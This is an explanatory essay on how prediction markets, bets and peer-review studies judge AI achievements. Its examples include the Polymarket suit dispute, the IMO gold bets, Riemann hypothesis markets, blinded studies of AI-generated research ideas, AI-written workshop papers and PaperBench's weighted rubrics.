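The market on Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes was harder to decide. Under its rule, quoted in Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, "Yes" would win if anyone photographed or filmed Ukraine's president "wearing a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025", as judged by a consensus of credible reporting. On 24 June Zelensky came to a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers, apparently made of the same fabric but looser than a classic Western suit. The BBC wrote that he had swapped military fatigues for a "black suit". Even a Polymarket-branded news account called it a suit, according to Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today*, before the company relabelled the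 account "community run".

On 1 July Polymarket stated that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed a suit. The first answer, "Yes", was disputed, and the question went to a vote, in which "No" received 93.25% and "Yes" 5.44%. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* puts the total trading volume at $242 million. That figure counts a share again each time somebody resells it, so much less money changed hands as a result of the ruling.

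The rule did not define a suit or specify how many reporters make a consensus. Its wording favoured "Yes", because the resolver was supposed to rely on the press, and prominent outlets had used the word "suit". The question was probably meant to test whether Zelensky would give up the military style he had worn since Russia's invasion, and this outfit was somewhere between that style and a conventional suit. Precedent favoured "No", because UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, as The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* recounts.

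"Yes" shares never traded above 20 cents in the final days. Polymarket Guide takes this as a sign that experienced traders knew the precedent. They may well have bet on "No" even if they thought Zelensky was wearing a suit, because the shares pay out on the ruling. The market price on an ambiguous question is a forecast of how the resolver will rule, so it is not independent evidence that the ruling was right.

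In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved a reform that limited proposals on Polymarket to approved addresses with good records, though Polymarket's documentation still states that anyone can propose. This should reduce the number of premature proposals like the one on minerals, but it doesn't change who votes or clarify vague wording. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute among traders in June 2026 over whether an interim agreement counted under a contract that required a "permanent" peace deal with Iran.

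### One Olympiad, several answers

Questions about AI achievements also contain vague words, including several in "win gold at the Olympiad". The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their experimental models had each solved five problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet, as the human contestants did.

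The two companies used different resolvers. OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof independently, finalised a score once all three agreed, and announced its result right after the closing ceremony. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the contest's own graders and waited until the following Monday to announce. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without the organisers' marking guidelines, which are not public.

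This mattered because the threshold for gold was 35 points. Losing one point on any of the five proofs would have dropped OpenAI from gold to silver, and strict and lenient graders often differ by a point over a small gap in a proof. OpenAI also chose its own graders, though their job was unusually well defined, since a complete proof of an Olympiad problem is much easier to recognise than a good grant proposal. OpenAI published the proofs, and Willison invited readers to compare them with Google DeepMind's. Letting outsiders check the work limits a resolver's discretion after the fact, even when the resolver has an interest in the result.

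The best-known forecasts of this event came from two people who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at under 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, put it at over 16%. No money was at stake, and Christiano proposed settling the bet in "epistemic credit", meaning how much weight observers should give each of them in future. If an AI won gold by 2025, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, doubling his weight relative to Christiano's. Otherwise Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

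They had borrowed their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems that required developers to release the AI as open source before the Olympiad began. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction false even though the capability existed, and bet on the "technical capability existing by end of 2025" instead. Neither model of July 2025 was public, so neither could have counted without this change.

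Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, based on a bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano, would resolve "Yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky could therefore have settled the market by declaring himself the winner, so requiring the loser to concede would have been safer. Traders also argued over whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Some said it couldn't, citing the words "built before the IMO", while others thought that a gold on unseen problems would settle the bet "at least in spirit". Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest still counted.

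In a later comment on the Manifold market, Christiano said he would concede if there were a "credible public announcement" that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had answered enough of the 2025 questions fully correctly to earn gold. He did not require official grading, so OpenAI's result might have been enough. Google DeepMind's announcement two days later meant that this no longer mattered.

Other questions about the same event came out differently:

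- Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, which covers several subjects, resolved "Yes" for mathematics.
- Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "No", because people outside the labs had to be able to run the model.
- Polymarket had a market with $1 million in volume, recorded in Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. Its first sentence required only that "any AI gets a gold medal", but its named sources were the Grand Challenge and another prize, the AIMO. "Yes" shares ended up trading at a tenth of a cent.
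- Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) needed an open-source system.

Much of the gap between these forecasts may have come from different definitions, but someone who compared them without reading the rules would conclude that the platforms disagreed about AI progress. One trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets stood at 30% and Manifold at 70%, and another suggested that the markets at 30% were probably about open-source AI.

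A clear answer may still be weak evidence about what people wanted to know. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. In 2022, Christiano had already expected luck in the choice of problems to decide many golds, so he gave a separate, lower probability (under 4%) to AI solving the single hardest problem. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, so the results counted against his forecast about gold but supported his forecast about the hardest problem.

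### Bets with a judge

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an AI could draw complicated scenes correctly. They agreed on five prompts, such as a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The AI would make ten pictures for each prompt, and Alexander would win if three of the five prompts produced at least one picture that was correct "in every particular". If he and the reader disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would judge.

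Three months later Alexander announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen. The model would not draw people, so he had used robots instead. Readers objected that the pictures still got details wrong. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge, then gave the question to professional labellers, who sided with the readers. Alexander withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he announced again that he had won, this time with pictures from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

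The bet specified five prompts, ten tries and a pass mark of three. Only the phrase "in every particular" required judgement, and Alexander, who stood to win, was the first to apply it. His mistake did little harm because he publicly retracted it and nobody had yet paid out. Traders in Polymarket's minerals market had no such remedy.

Bets on whether something will happen *by* a date also pose a general problem, because the "Yes" side can try again after every failed claim and needs only one to be accepted. If a resolver wrongly accepts one weak claim in twenty, and ten weak claims come in before the deadline, the chance of at least one false "Yes" is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A resolver accurate enough for a single decision may therefore be too lenient for a question that stays open for years.

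Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, agreed on a more ambitious bet at the end of 2024. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage wins, and Brundage gives $20,000 if he loses. For these odds to make sense, Brundage needs to think his chance of winning is more than 20/22, or about 91%.

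Some of the tasks are easy to check, such as writing legal briefs without inventing cases. Three depend on taste, because AI has to write books of Pulitzer calibre and screenplays of Oscar calibre, and make scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre, each with little or no human involvement. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so even if AI does the other seven, he cannot win unless the judges accept at least one of these three. The Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel committees have their own disagreements about which work is good enough, and in the experiments on peer review, judges agreed least about the best work.

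### Mathematics markets after the Riemann hypothesis

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the most famous conjecture in number theory in November 2026. The Lean community verified the proof by computer. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had still expected a solution in about 2035. Nobody disputes that the proof is correct, but markets about it can still resolve differently because their creators made different choices about what counts as a solution and who deserves the credit.

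Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. A correct proof does not count until an editor accepts it, so the resolution depends on a slow process and on the tastes of editors and reviewers. The market also has separate answers for a human, an AI and a collaboration. Alpöge writes that he guided the pair to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Collaboration is the natural answer in that case, but a proof in which the human had only chosen the problem would be much harder to classify.

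A resolution rule can also give an AI too much credit. On Manifold's market *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, someone asked whether an AI would count if it merely reproduced a human's proof from its training data, and the market's creator said yes. This is a fair reading of "write the proof", and it gave traders a definite answer in advance. But the market could then have resolved "Yes" without any AI doing new mathematics, and most people presumably wanted to forecast whether an AI would do that.

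A prize-giving body can also settle a question. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* covers the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and it counts a solution even if the institute has not recognised it. Octagon AI analyses a market on which Millennium Prize comes next, which requires the institute to award the money. The two rules can now give different results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. The Riemann hypothesis followed two months later, but the institute is withholding that prize for now, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

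The price of a bet on a mathematical result combines the chance that somebody finds a proof with the chance that the resolver accepts it in time. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, the chance on real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP (whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve) before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. On Kalshi, traders gave a 16% chance to a verified answer within the next 37 days, which Mowshowitz considers too high. If traders think a proof has a 30% chance of appearing by the deadline, and that one in three such proofs would come too late for verification, a contract that pays $1 should cost 20 cents. Reading that price as the probability of a proof would underestimate the probability by a third.

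### Choosing between the letter and the intent

With a literal rule, people know what they are betting on, and a biased resolver is easier to catch. But people write the rules before they know what will happen. The Grand Challenge required open-source systems, presumably so that others could check the results, and then the first gold-medal results came from private models whose proofs anybody could read. A resolver who follows the intent can handle such surprises, provided that people trust them to say what the intent was. Polymarket tries to combine the two approaches. It can add clarifications after trading has begun, but these may not change a question's "fundamental intent". Since Polymarket writes the clarifications, it also has a large say in what that intent was.

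Whether to resolve a question by its spirit or its literal wording should probably depend on the stakes and on who resolves it. Christiano could rule on the spirit of his own forecast because readers knew him, he gave his reasons in public and he had little to gain. None of this is true of anonymous token holders with shares in the market, so a literal rule with a named source is safer for them, even if the result sometimes goes against the question's intent.

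Most question writers try to solve the problem by adding more detailed conditions. The Manifold market on the 2025 Olympiad limited time and internet access, set a deadline for reporting, and allowed proofs in either ordinary language or Lean. Such conditions settle real disputes. In Manifold's *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader could work out that a result by the company Harmonic probably would not count, because its system took more than four and a half hours on some problems. But each condition also adds a way for the question to resolve "No" for reasons that nobody cares about, as the open-source requirement did.

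Naming a judge in advance works better for cases that nobody foresaw. The judge should have no money on the outcome, and both sides should agree on the choice before either knows whom it would favour. Alexander's bet had such a judge, but he first declared victory without consulting the judge. A panel, as in the bet between Brundage and Marcus, reduces the effect of one person's quirks but does less about tastes that all the panellists share.

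A fallback source helps if the first one doesn't publish an answer. Polymarket's Olympiad question named two sources, but both were separate prizes with their own rules, and neither was meant to report what happened at the Olympiad. Polymarket still reused the wording for 2026 (Struct, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*). A better fallback would be an organisation that can be relied on to publish an answer, such as the Olympiad's own graders, plus a default outcome if it doesn't. Some Manifold authors resolve their questions the way another market does, which saves effort but copies any mistake made there.

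Annulling a question seems fair when its wording is too ambiguous to settle. On Metaculus, forecasters lose only their points on that question, but annulment also removes disputed cases from their record, which then shows only how well they predict events whose outcomes everyone can agree on. When money is involved, annulment creates winners and losers. UMA's voters can choose an "unknown" option that pays both sides 50 cents a share. Anyone who had bought "Yes" at 10 cents would then receive five times what they paid, which gives them a reason to argue that the question was unclear. Refunding the purchase price is also difficult, because earlier owners may have already sold their shares at a profit and left.

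Splitting the question shows most clearly where people disagree. When David Budden claimed to have a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in late 2025, Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* listed separate outcomes for a proof that mathematicians accept, a mathematical error, a bug in Lean, and code that compiles but states a trivial or different problem. A yes/no market would have hidden these differences, much as a single referee's grade hides whether a paper was wrong or dull. If there are several failures, the market's author still has to choose the "primary" one. For the Olympiad, one could have asked separately whether a model solved five problems, whether official graders confirmed it, and whether the public could use the model. In July 2025, the first answer would have been yes for both companies, the second yes only for Google DeepMind, and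 the third no for both.

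## AI-generated ideas and papers before human reviewers

People betting on the Olympiad could argue about a score, but a research idea doesn't have one. Researchers who want to know whether AI has good ideas therefore usually mix AI-generated ideas with human ones, hide who wrote each, and ask experts to rate them all.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large experiment of this kind, with 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Of the 104, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, including 24 who did both. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the scores are out of date, but later studies still use the design.

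### Scoring ideas that nobody has tried

Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as factual errors or social bias, and proposed a new way of prompting a language model. Writers had ten days, spent 5.5 hours on average and earned $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas. To produce the AI ideas, software gave Claude related papers and had it write 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Claude then ranked the distinct ideas in a tournament of paired comparisons.

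Reviewers scored three sets of 49 ideas: the human ones, the AI's own top choices, and AI ideas that Chenglei Si, the first author, picked by hand. The two AI sets shared 17 ideas.

Every human idea had an AI counterpart on the same topic, because otherwise the experiment might only have measured which topics reviewers like. All the proposals followed the same template, from problem statement to fallback plan, and a language model rewrote them in one style. Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI proposals from the human ones. The AI's top choices were still longer, averaging 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the human ideas.

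| Mean score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, AI's choice | AI ideas, Si's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Two reviews of the same idea are not independent, and some reviewers are more generous than others, so Si and colleagues tested the differences between AI and human ideas in three ways. The data points were individual reviews in the first test, each idea's average score in the second, and the gap between each reviewer's scores for AI and human ideas in the third. The AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty in all three tests, but there was no significant difference in feasibility or expected effectiveness in any of them. The novelty advantage was moderate. If the ideas' average scores follow a bell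 curve, a random AI idea scores higher on novelty than a random human one about two times in three.

Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). One reviewer said of a human idea, "I don't think this will be a groundbreaking finding, but it will probably work." A proposal like that got little credit for being likely to work.

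To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66.0% for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for language model papers at ICLR 2024. The obvious explanation for the lower agreement on ideas is that conference reviewers can see results. Another is that most ideas had only two or three reviewers, so a half was often one person.

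The published standard deviations also suggest that the scores were very noisy. Individual overall scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8, and ideas had about 2.3 reviews each. If all the ideas within a set were equally good, their average scores would still have a standard deviation of about 1.8/√2.3 = 1.19. The actual figure was about 1.25, which implies that a single reviewer's overall score had a reliability of only about 0.1.

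Noise on this scale makes the score of any one idea nearly useless, but it mostly averages out over a hundred reviews, so it doesn't explain the difference in novelty. A bias shared by the reviewers might explain it. For example, they may have mistaken unfamiliar vocabulary for originality. The AI ideas included "Temporal Bias Decay Simulation" and "Empathetic Cascading Networks", while one of the human ideas was called "Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge".

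The choice of ideas also favoured the AI. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, which is close to their median. The AI's entries were its best few out of 200 ideas. As *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out, the experiment compares two procedures for generating and selecting ideas. It can't show whether an expert's best idea would beat the AI's best.

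Si had discretion too, since he chose one set of AI ideas and checked the rewritten human ones. He had expected the AI to win, and his co-authors, who expected no difference, disclosed his prediction along with their own. But the ideas the AI chose scored nearly as well on novelty as the ones he chose, so his selection did not produce the main result.

### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked by paying researchers to carry them out. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea from the first study without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. The 43 researchers who finished carried out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, spending 103 hours each on average, and wrote up the results in short papers. Another 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

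| Mean score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every measure, while the human ideas held steady on everything except the overall score. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four measures, and the ranking flipped on each. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. With each review as a data point, they scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But this counts the four or five reviews of one paper as if they were separate ideas. With each idea as a data point, none of the final differences is significant.

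The size of the fall is also somewhat misleading. The AI ideas in the second study happened to be ones that reviewers had rated highly, perhaps too highly. Their expected effectiveness had averaged 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10. Because the scores are so noisy, a second set of reviewers would probably have moved both groups closer to the first study's overall averages even if nobody had run an experiment. That could account for about 0.7 or 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell more than the human ideas' scores.

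It cannot account for the fall in novelty scores, because the executed ideas had started close to the usual averages on novelty. The fall is also odd because an idea does not become less original when it fails. Reviewers may have let disappointing results lower all their scores, or they may have seen from the working code that the method was a familiar one under a new name.

### What reviewers could see only afterwards

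Reviewers of the proposals had to imagine the results, and many gave the idea the benefit of the doubt. One wrote that a project would be worthy of any conference "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but that otherwise it might not produce a paper at all. Once the experiments had been run, almost all reviewers discussed how well the method had performed. They also noticed weaknesses that were already visible in the proposals, including missing comparisons with earlier methods, unusual metrics and high computing costs. Reviewers apparently read an experiment plan much less carefully than a finished experiment.

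Some ideas also lost their best feature when researchers carried them out. Six of the AI proposals, but none of the human-written ones, included human evaluations that were too slow or expensive to run. One proposal was to recruit native speakers and cultural experts, which a reviewer called a potential "major contribution". The researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model, and a reviewer of the resulting paper complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. It seems fair to count this against the idea, since everyone had been told to propose something feasible within three months. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions.

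The organisers allowed changes to the experiments but not to the method itself. Human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas 3.1, and reviewers found both groups equally faithful to the original proposals. The changes are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though swapping a dataset counts the same as losing the native speakers in these averages.

The skill of the person doing the work is harder to separate from the quality of the idea. Random assignment should balance skill between the two groups, but each idea had only one executor, so a poor paper could be the result of a bad idea or poor execution. People spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea. The AI ideas may have needed less work, or people may have lost interest when early results were poor. Giving each idea to two or three researchers would help, but each extra researcher would add about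 a hundred hours of work per idea. The time required is one reason for the interest in models that predict experimental results.

The study concerned prompting, where a project takes weeks and needs little hardware. Even there, scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and excitement scores for AI ideas were negatively correlated. Other research suggests that the problem is not specific to Claude 3.5. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes the IdeaBench benchmark, on which many models score above 0.6 for novelty and below 0.5 for feasibility. It also cites SoundnessBench as evidence that AI graders, too, are overly optimistic about proposals.

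### An AI paper at a workshop

Submitting finished papers to ordinary peer review avoids some of these problems, because the reviewers can see results. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. They sent three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which collects negative and unexpected results. The workshop received 43 submissions in total. Its organisers had agreed to the experiment, and reviewers knew that some papers might come from an AI but not which ones.

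One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in roughly the top 45% and above the acceptance threshold. The other two fell below the threshold. The successful paper reported that a technique meant to help neural networks recombine things they have learned did not work, a negative result that suited the workshop. The team withdrew the paper after the reviews, as agreed beforehand.

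Yamada and colleagues reviewed the paper more harshly than the official reviewers did. They checked the code and found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. They also found a wrong figure caption and a claim that the paper's graph contradicted. They judged the paper a borderline accept for a workshop and thought none of the three papers was good enough for a main conference.

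They also warned that readers might think the technique acted on the network's hidden states, when it acted on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each symbol before the network processes it). The reviewer who gave the 7 made this mistake. Another reviewer, who gave a 6, chose a confidence level meaning they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Neither reviewer mentioned the overlapping data.

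Sakana AI called the experiment the "Turing Test" of science. In a Turing test, the judge tries to tell the machine from the human. The workshop's reviewers judged whether each paper was good enough to accept, so they could have accepted a paper even if they were sure an AI had written it.

People also filtered the work heavily before the reviewers saw it. The system proposed about forty ideas. The team picked three, ran the whole process several times for each, and submitted the best paper from each set of runs. Nobody edited the text or code. Yamada and colleagues compare the selection to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to submit. The comparison is reasonable, but that decision takes research taste, which people supplied in this case.

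The team says it wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, not how often it does so. One success in three attempts gives only a very rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 91%. That estimate applies only to papers that had already passed two rounds of selection. By the team's figures, workshops typically accept 60–80% of submissions and leading conferences 20–30%. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance, at most half the usual workshop rate, the chance that at least one of three would get in would be about two in three.

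### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

In October 2025, a group based mainly at Stanford held Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems had to be the main authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that it received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 also went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

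The AI reviewers had identical instructions but scored papers very differently, so the choice of reviewers affected which papers passed as much as the pass mark of 4 did. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.2. If the organisers had replaced Gemini with a model as strict as GPT-5, papers' averages would have fallen by about 0.64 points, and many of the 79 might never have reached a human reviewer.

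On the 79 papers reviewed by both the AI reviewers and a human expert, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.9 points on average and Gemini's by 2.7. One paper was "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless" in Gemini's review, but the human reviewer suspected that the authors had shown only the positive results. These gaps probably exaggerate the AI reviewers' usual generosity, since papers reached the human stage by scoring well with them. Nobody knows whether human experts would have liked any of the 174 papers that the AI reviewers eliminated.

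Bianchi and colleagues conclude that accepted papers had more human guidance. Submitting authors declared that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. This means about 12% of these papers were accepted, compared with about 21% of the rest. The difference is suggestive but could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). The share of papers in which AI did more than half the work at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

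An automated check found at least one suspicious reference in 56% of the submissions. A suspicious reference may be to a real paper but contain an error. In a test of literature searches by AI models from mid-2025, *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found that 3% of the references were to papers that don't exist, while 64% were to real papers but got some detail wrong, such as the year or the link.

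### Blinded comparisons in 2026

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, is a companion to that literature test and is hosted by Kavli IPMU, a physics and mathematics institute at the University of Tokyo. The study used eight research projects conceived by human experts. For each one, a human researcher, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek separately wrote a one-page plan. Four physicists, all co-authors of the study, and two newer AI models then scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

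The human reviewers gave the human plans 3.52 on average and the AI plans 3.51. The AI reviewers scored the human plans about the same (3.59 and 3.47) but gave the AI plans 4.47 and 4.41. Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias. Nobody carried out the plans, though, so the study can't show whether the human or the AI reviewers judged them more accurately.

The scoring rubric may partly explain why the AI reviewers preferred AI plans. It rewards coherent phases, named tools and plans for what might go wrong, which AI models tend to include whether or not a project needs them. The preference was about 1.2 points on clarity and on tools, but only about 0.6 on methods and on feasibility. AI judges also strongly favoured hypotheses from language models when scoring novelty in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, where 6,749 scientists rated AI hypotheses based on their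 own recent papers.

The review was also less blind than intended. Human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, and both AI reviewers correctly identified all 32 plans. Some of the human reviewers' guesses had weak reasons behind them, and one guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans". A reviewer who disliked AI writing, or wanted to be scrupulously fair to it, could have let the guess affect the score.

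Scores for the human plans varied widely between projects. Reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight, and the AI plans did best where the human plan was thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the quality of the human plan and the AI's lead over it. But the lead is the AI score minus the human score, so a better human plan automatically reduces it. Even if AI and human scores were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would be −0.71. The more useful conclusion is that the result of such a contest depends on how hard the humans try. The plans also took the research idea as given, so this comparison doesn't test whether AI can find a good project.

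*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) compares whole papers. Ten specialists scored 20 papers on diagnosing an eye disease from photographs. Some of the papers were written by the team's own AI system, and others came from established conferences. The AI papers scored about as well as the human ones, except on the range of datasets and comparisons, where they scored slightly lower (3.44 against 3.68 out of 5). The team assembled the set and described the human papers as high-impact, so the specialists may well have recognised some of them. The team also concedes that its system's methods do not yet match the best existing ones.

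The medical team also cites as evidence that the ICAIS 2025 conference accepted one of the system's papers. According to *MLReplicate* (2026), ICAIS had an automated review process with three AI reviewers. The MLReplicate team put 37 AI-written papers through it, and only the 10 that passed went on to human reviewers. Acceptance there may therefore reflect the judgement of AI reviewers more than that of human ones.

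### How much a pass is worth

When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, each rejected about half of what the other accepted, so a single acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality. It can be even weaker for an AI-generated paper, because the meaning of an acceptance depends on the other submissions.

Suppose a workshop accepts 80% of good papers and 40% of poor ones. If half the submissions are good, it accepts 60% overall, and two-thirds of the accepted papers are good. Now suppose an AI system submits papers of which only 10% are good. The same reviewers accept 44% of them, and just 18% of the accepted ones are good. Having people pick the best papers before submission raises the share of accepted papers that are good, but then the result partly measures those people's judgement.

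The 40% figure might change too. Reviewers have limited time, and a clear, well-organised paper used to be a sign that someone had worked carefully on it. NeurIPS (2026) gave a related reason for requiring position paper track submissions to be substantially human-written, saying that AI-generated text "is often slick" but can depart from what the authors meant. A reviewer who treats polish as a sign of care will accept more poor papers from a system that always writes well.

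It is also getting harder to be sure that human reviewers aren't using language models. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had used language models after agreeing to rules that limited or banned this. These are only the cases the organisers caught. If AI reviewers favour AI writing, as they did in the Kavli study, undisclosed use would give AI papers an advantage in reviews that appear to be done by humans.

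An acceptance shows that a system can produce a paper that a few reviewers find good enough for a particular venue. Before 2025, no fully AI-generated paper had met even that standard. To show that a system does research as well as people do, its developers would have to submit everything it produces, or a random sample, and compare the acceptance rate with that of human papers at the same venue. Someone would also have to check the code, since the reviewers of the workshop paper did not mention its most serious flaw.

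## Rubrics and AI graders for papers and proofs

The workshop reviewers who accepted Sakana AI's paper gave it overall scores and did not have to check whether its test data overlapped with its training data. A rubric can include that check. It replaces one big question, such as whether a paper is good, with many small ones, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Small questions are also easier to delegate to a language model, so people often use rubrics and AI graders together.

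### One score from thousands of checks

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. There is no answer key for checking whether code replicates a paper, so the team wrote a rubric for each one. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total. Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then corrected and approved it. The process took weeks per paper.

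Each rubric is a tree. At the top is a broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions, which splits into narrower ones until an expert could check each in under 15 minutes. These final requirements, called leaves, ask whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. The grader marks each leaf 1 or 0. Every requirement has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its neighbours, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it:

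branch score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Repeating this up to the top gives a score from 0 to 100%. The best agent in the main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now outdated, and scored 21.0%.

Grading one submission took experts tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an AI grader that does it for about $66. To test it, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the AI grader's marks with their own leaf by leaf, treating the human marks as correct. The AI grader reached an F1 score of 0.83, against 0.49 for random marking. Its random errors largely average out over hundreds of leaves, but if it consistently marked too generously, the overall score would be too high.

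### How weights pick the winner

Suppose a paper proposes a new method and compares it with older ones. Its rubric has two branches, code and results, with two leaves each.

| Requirement | Share of its branch | Submission A | Submission B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the new method | 1/2 | pass | pass |
| Code for the older methods | 1/2 | pass | fail |
| Results match for the new method | 3/4 | fail | pass |
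| Results match for the older methods | 1/4 | pass | fail |

A scores 1 on code and 0.25 on results, while B scores 0.5 and 0.75. If code counts twice as much as results, A wins:

- A: (2 × 1 + 0.25) / 3 = 75%
- B: (2 × 0.5 + 0.75) / 3 = 58%

With the same marks, B wins by 67% to 50% if results count twice as much as code, and the two tie at 62.5% if the weights are equal. Both sets of weights are reasonable, since someone interested in reproducing science would give more weight to results and someone interested in programming ability would give more to code.

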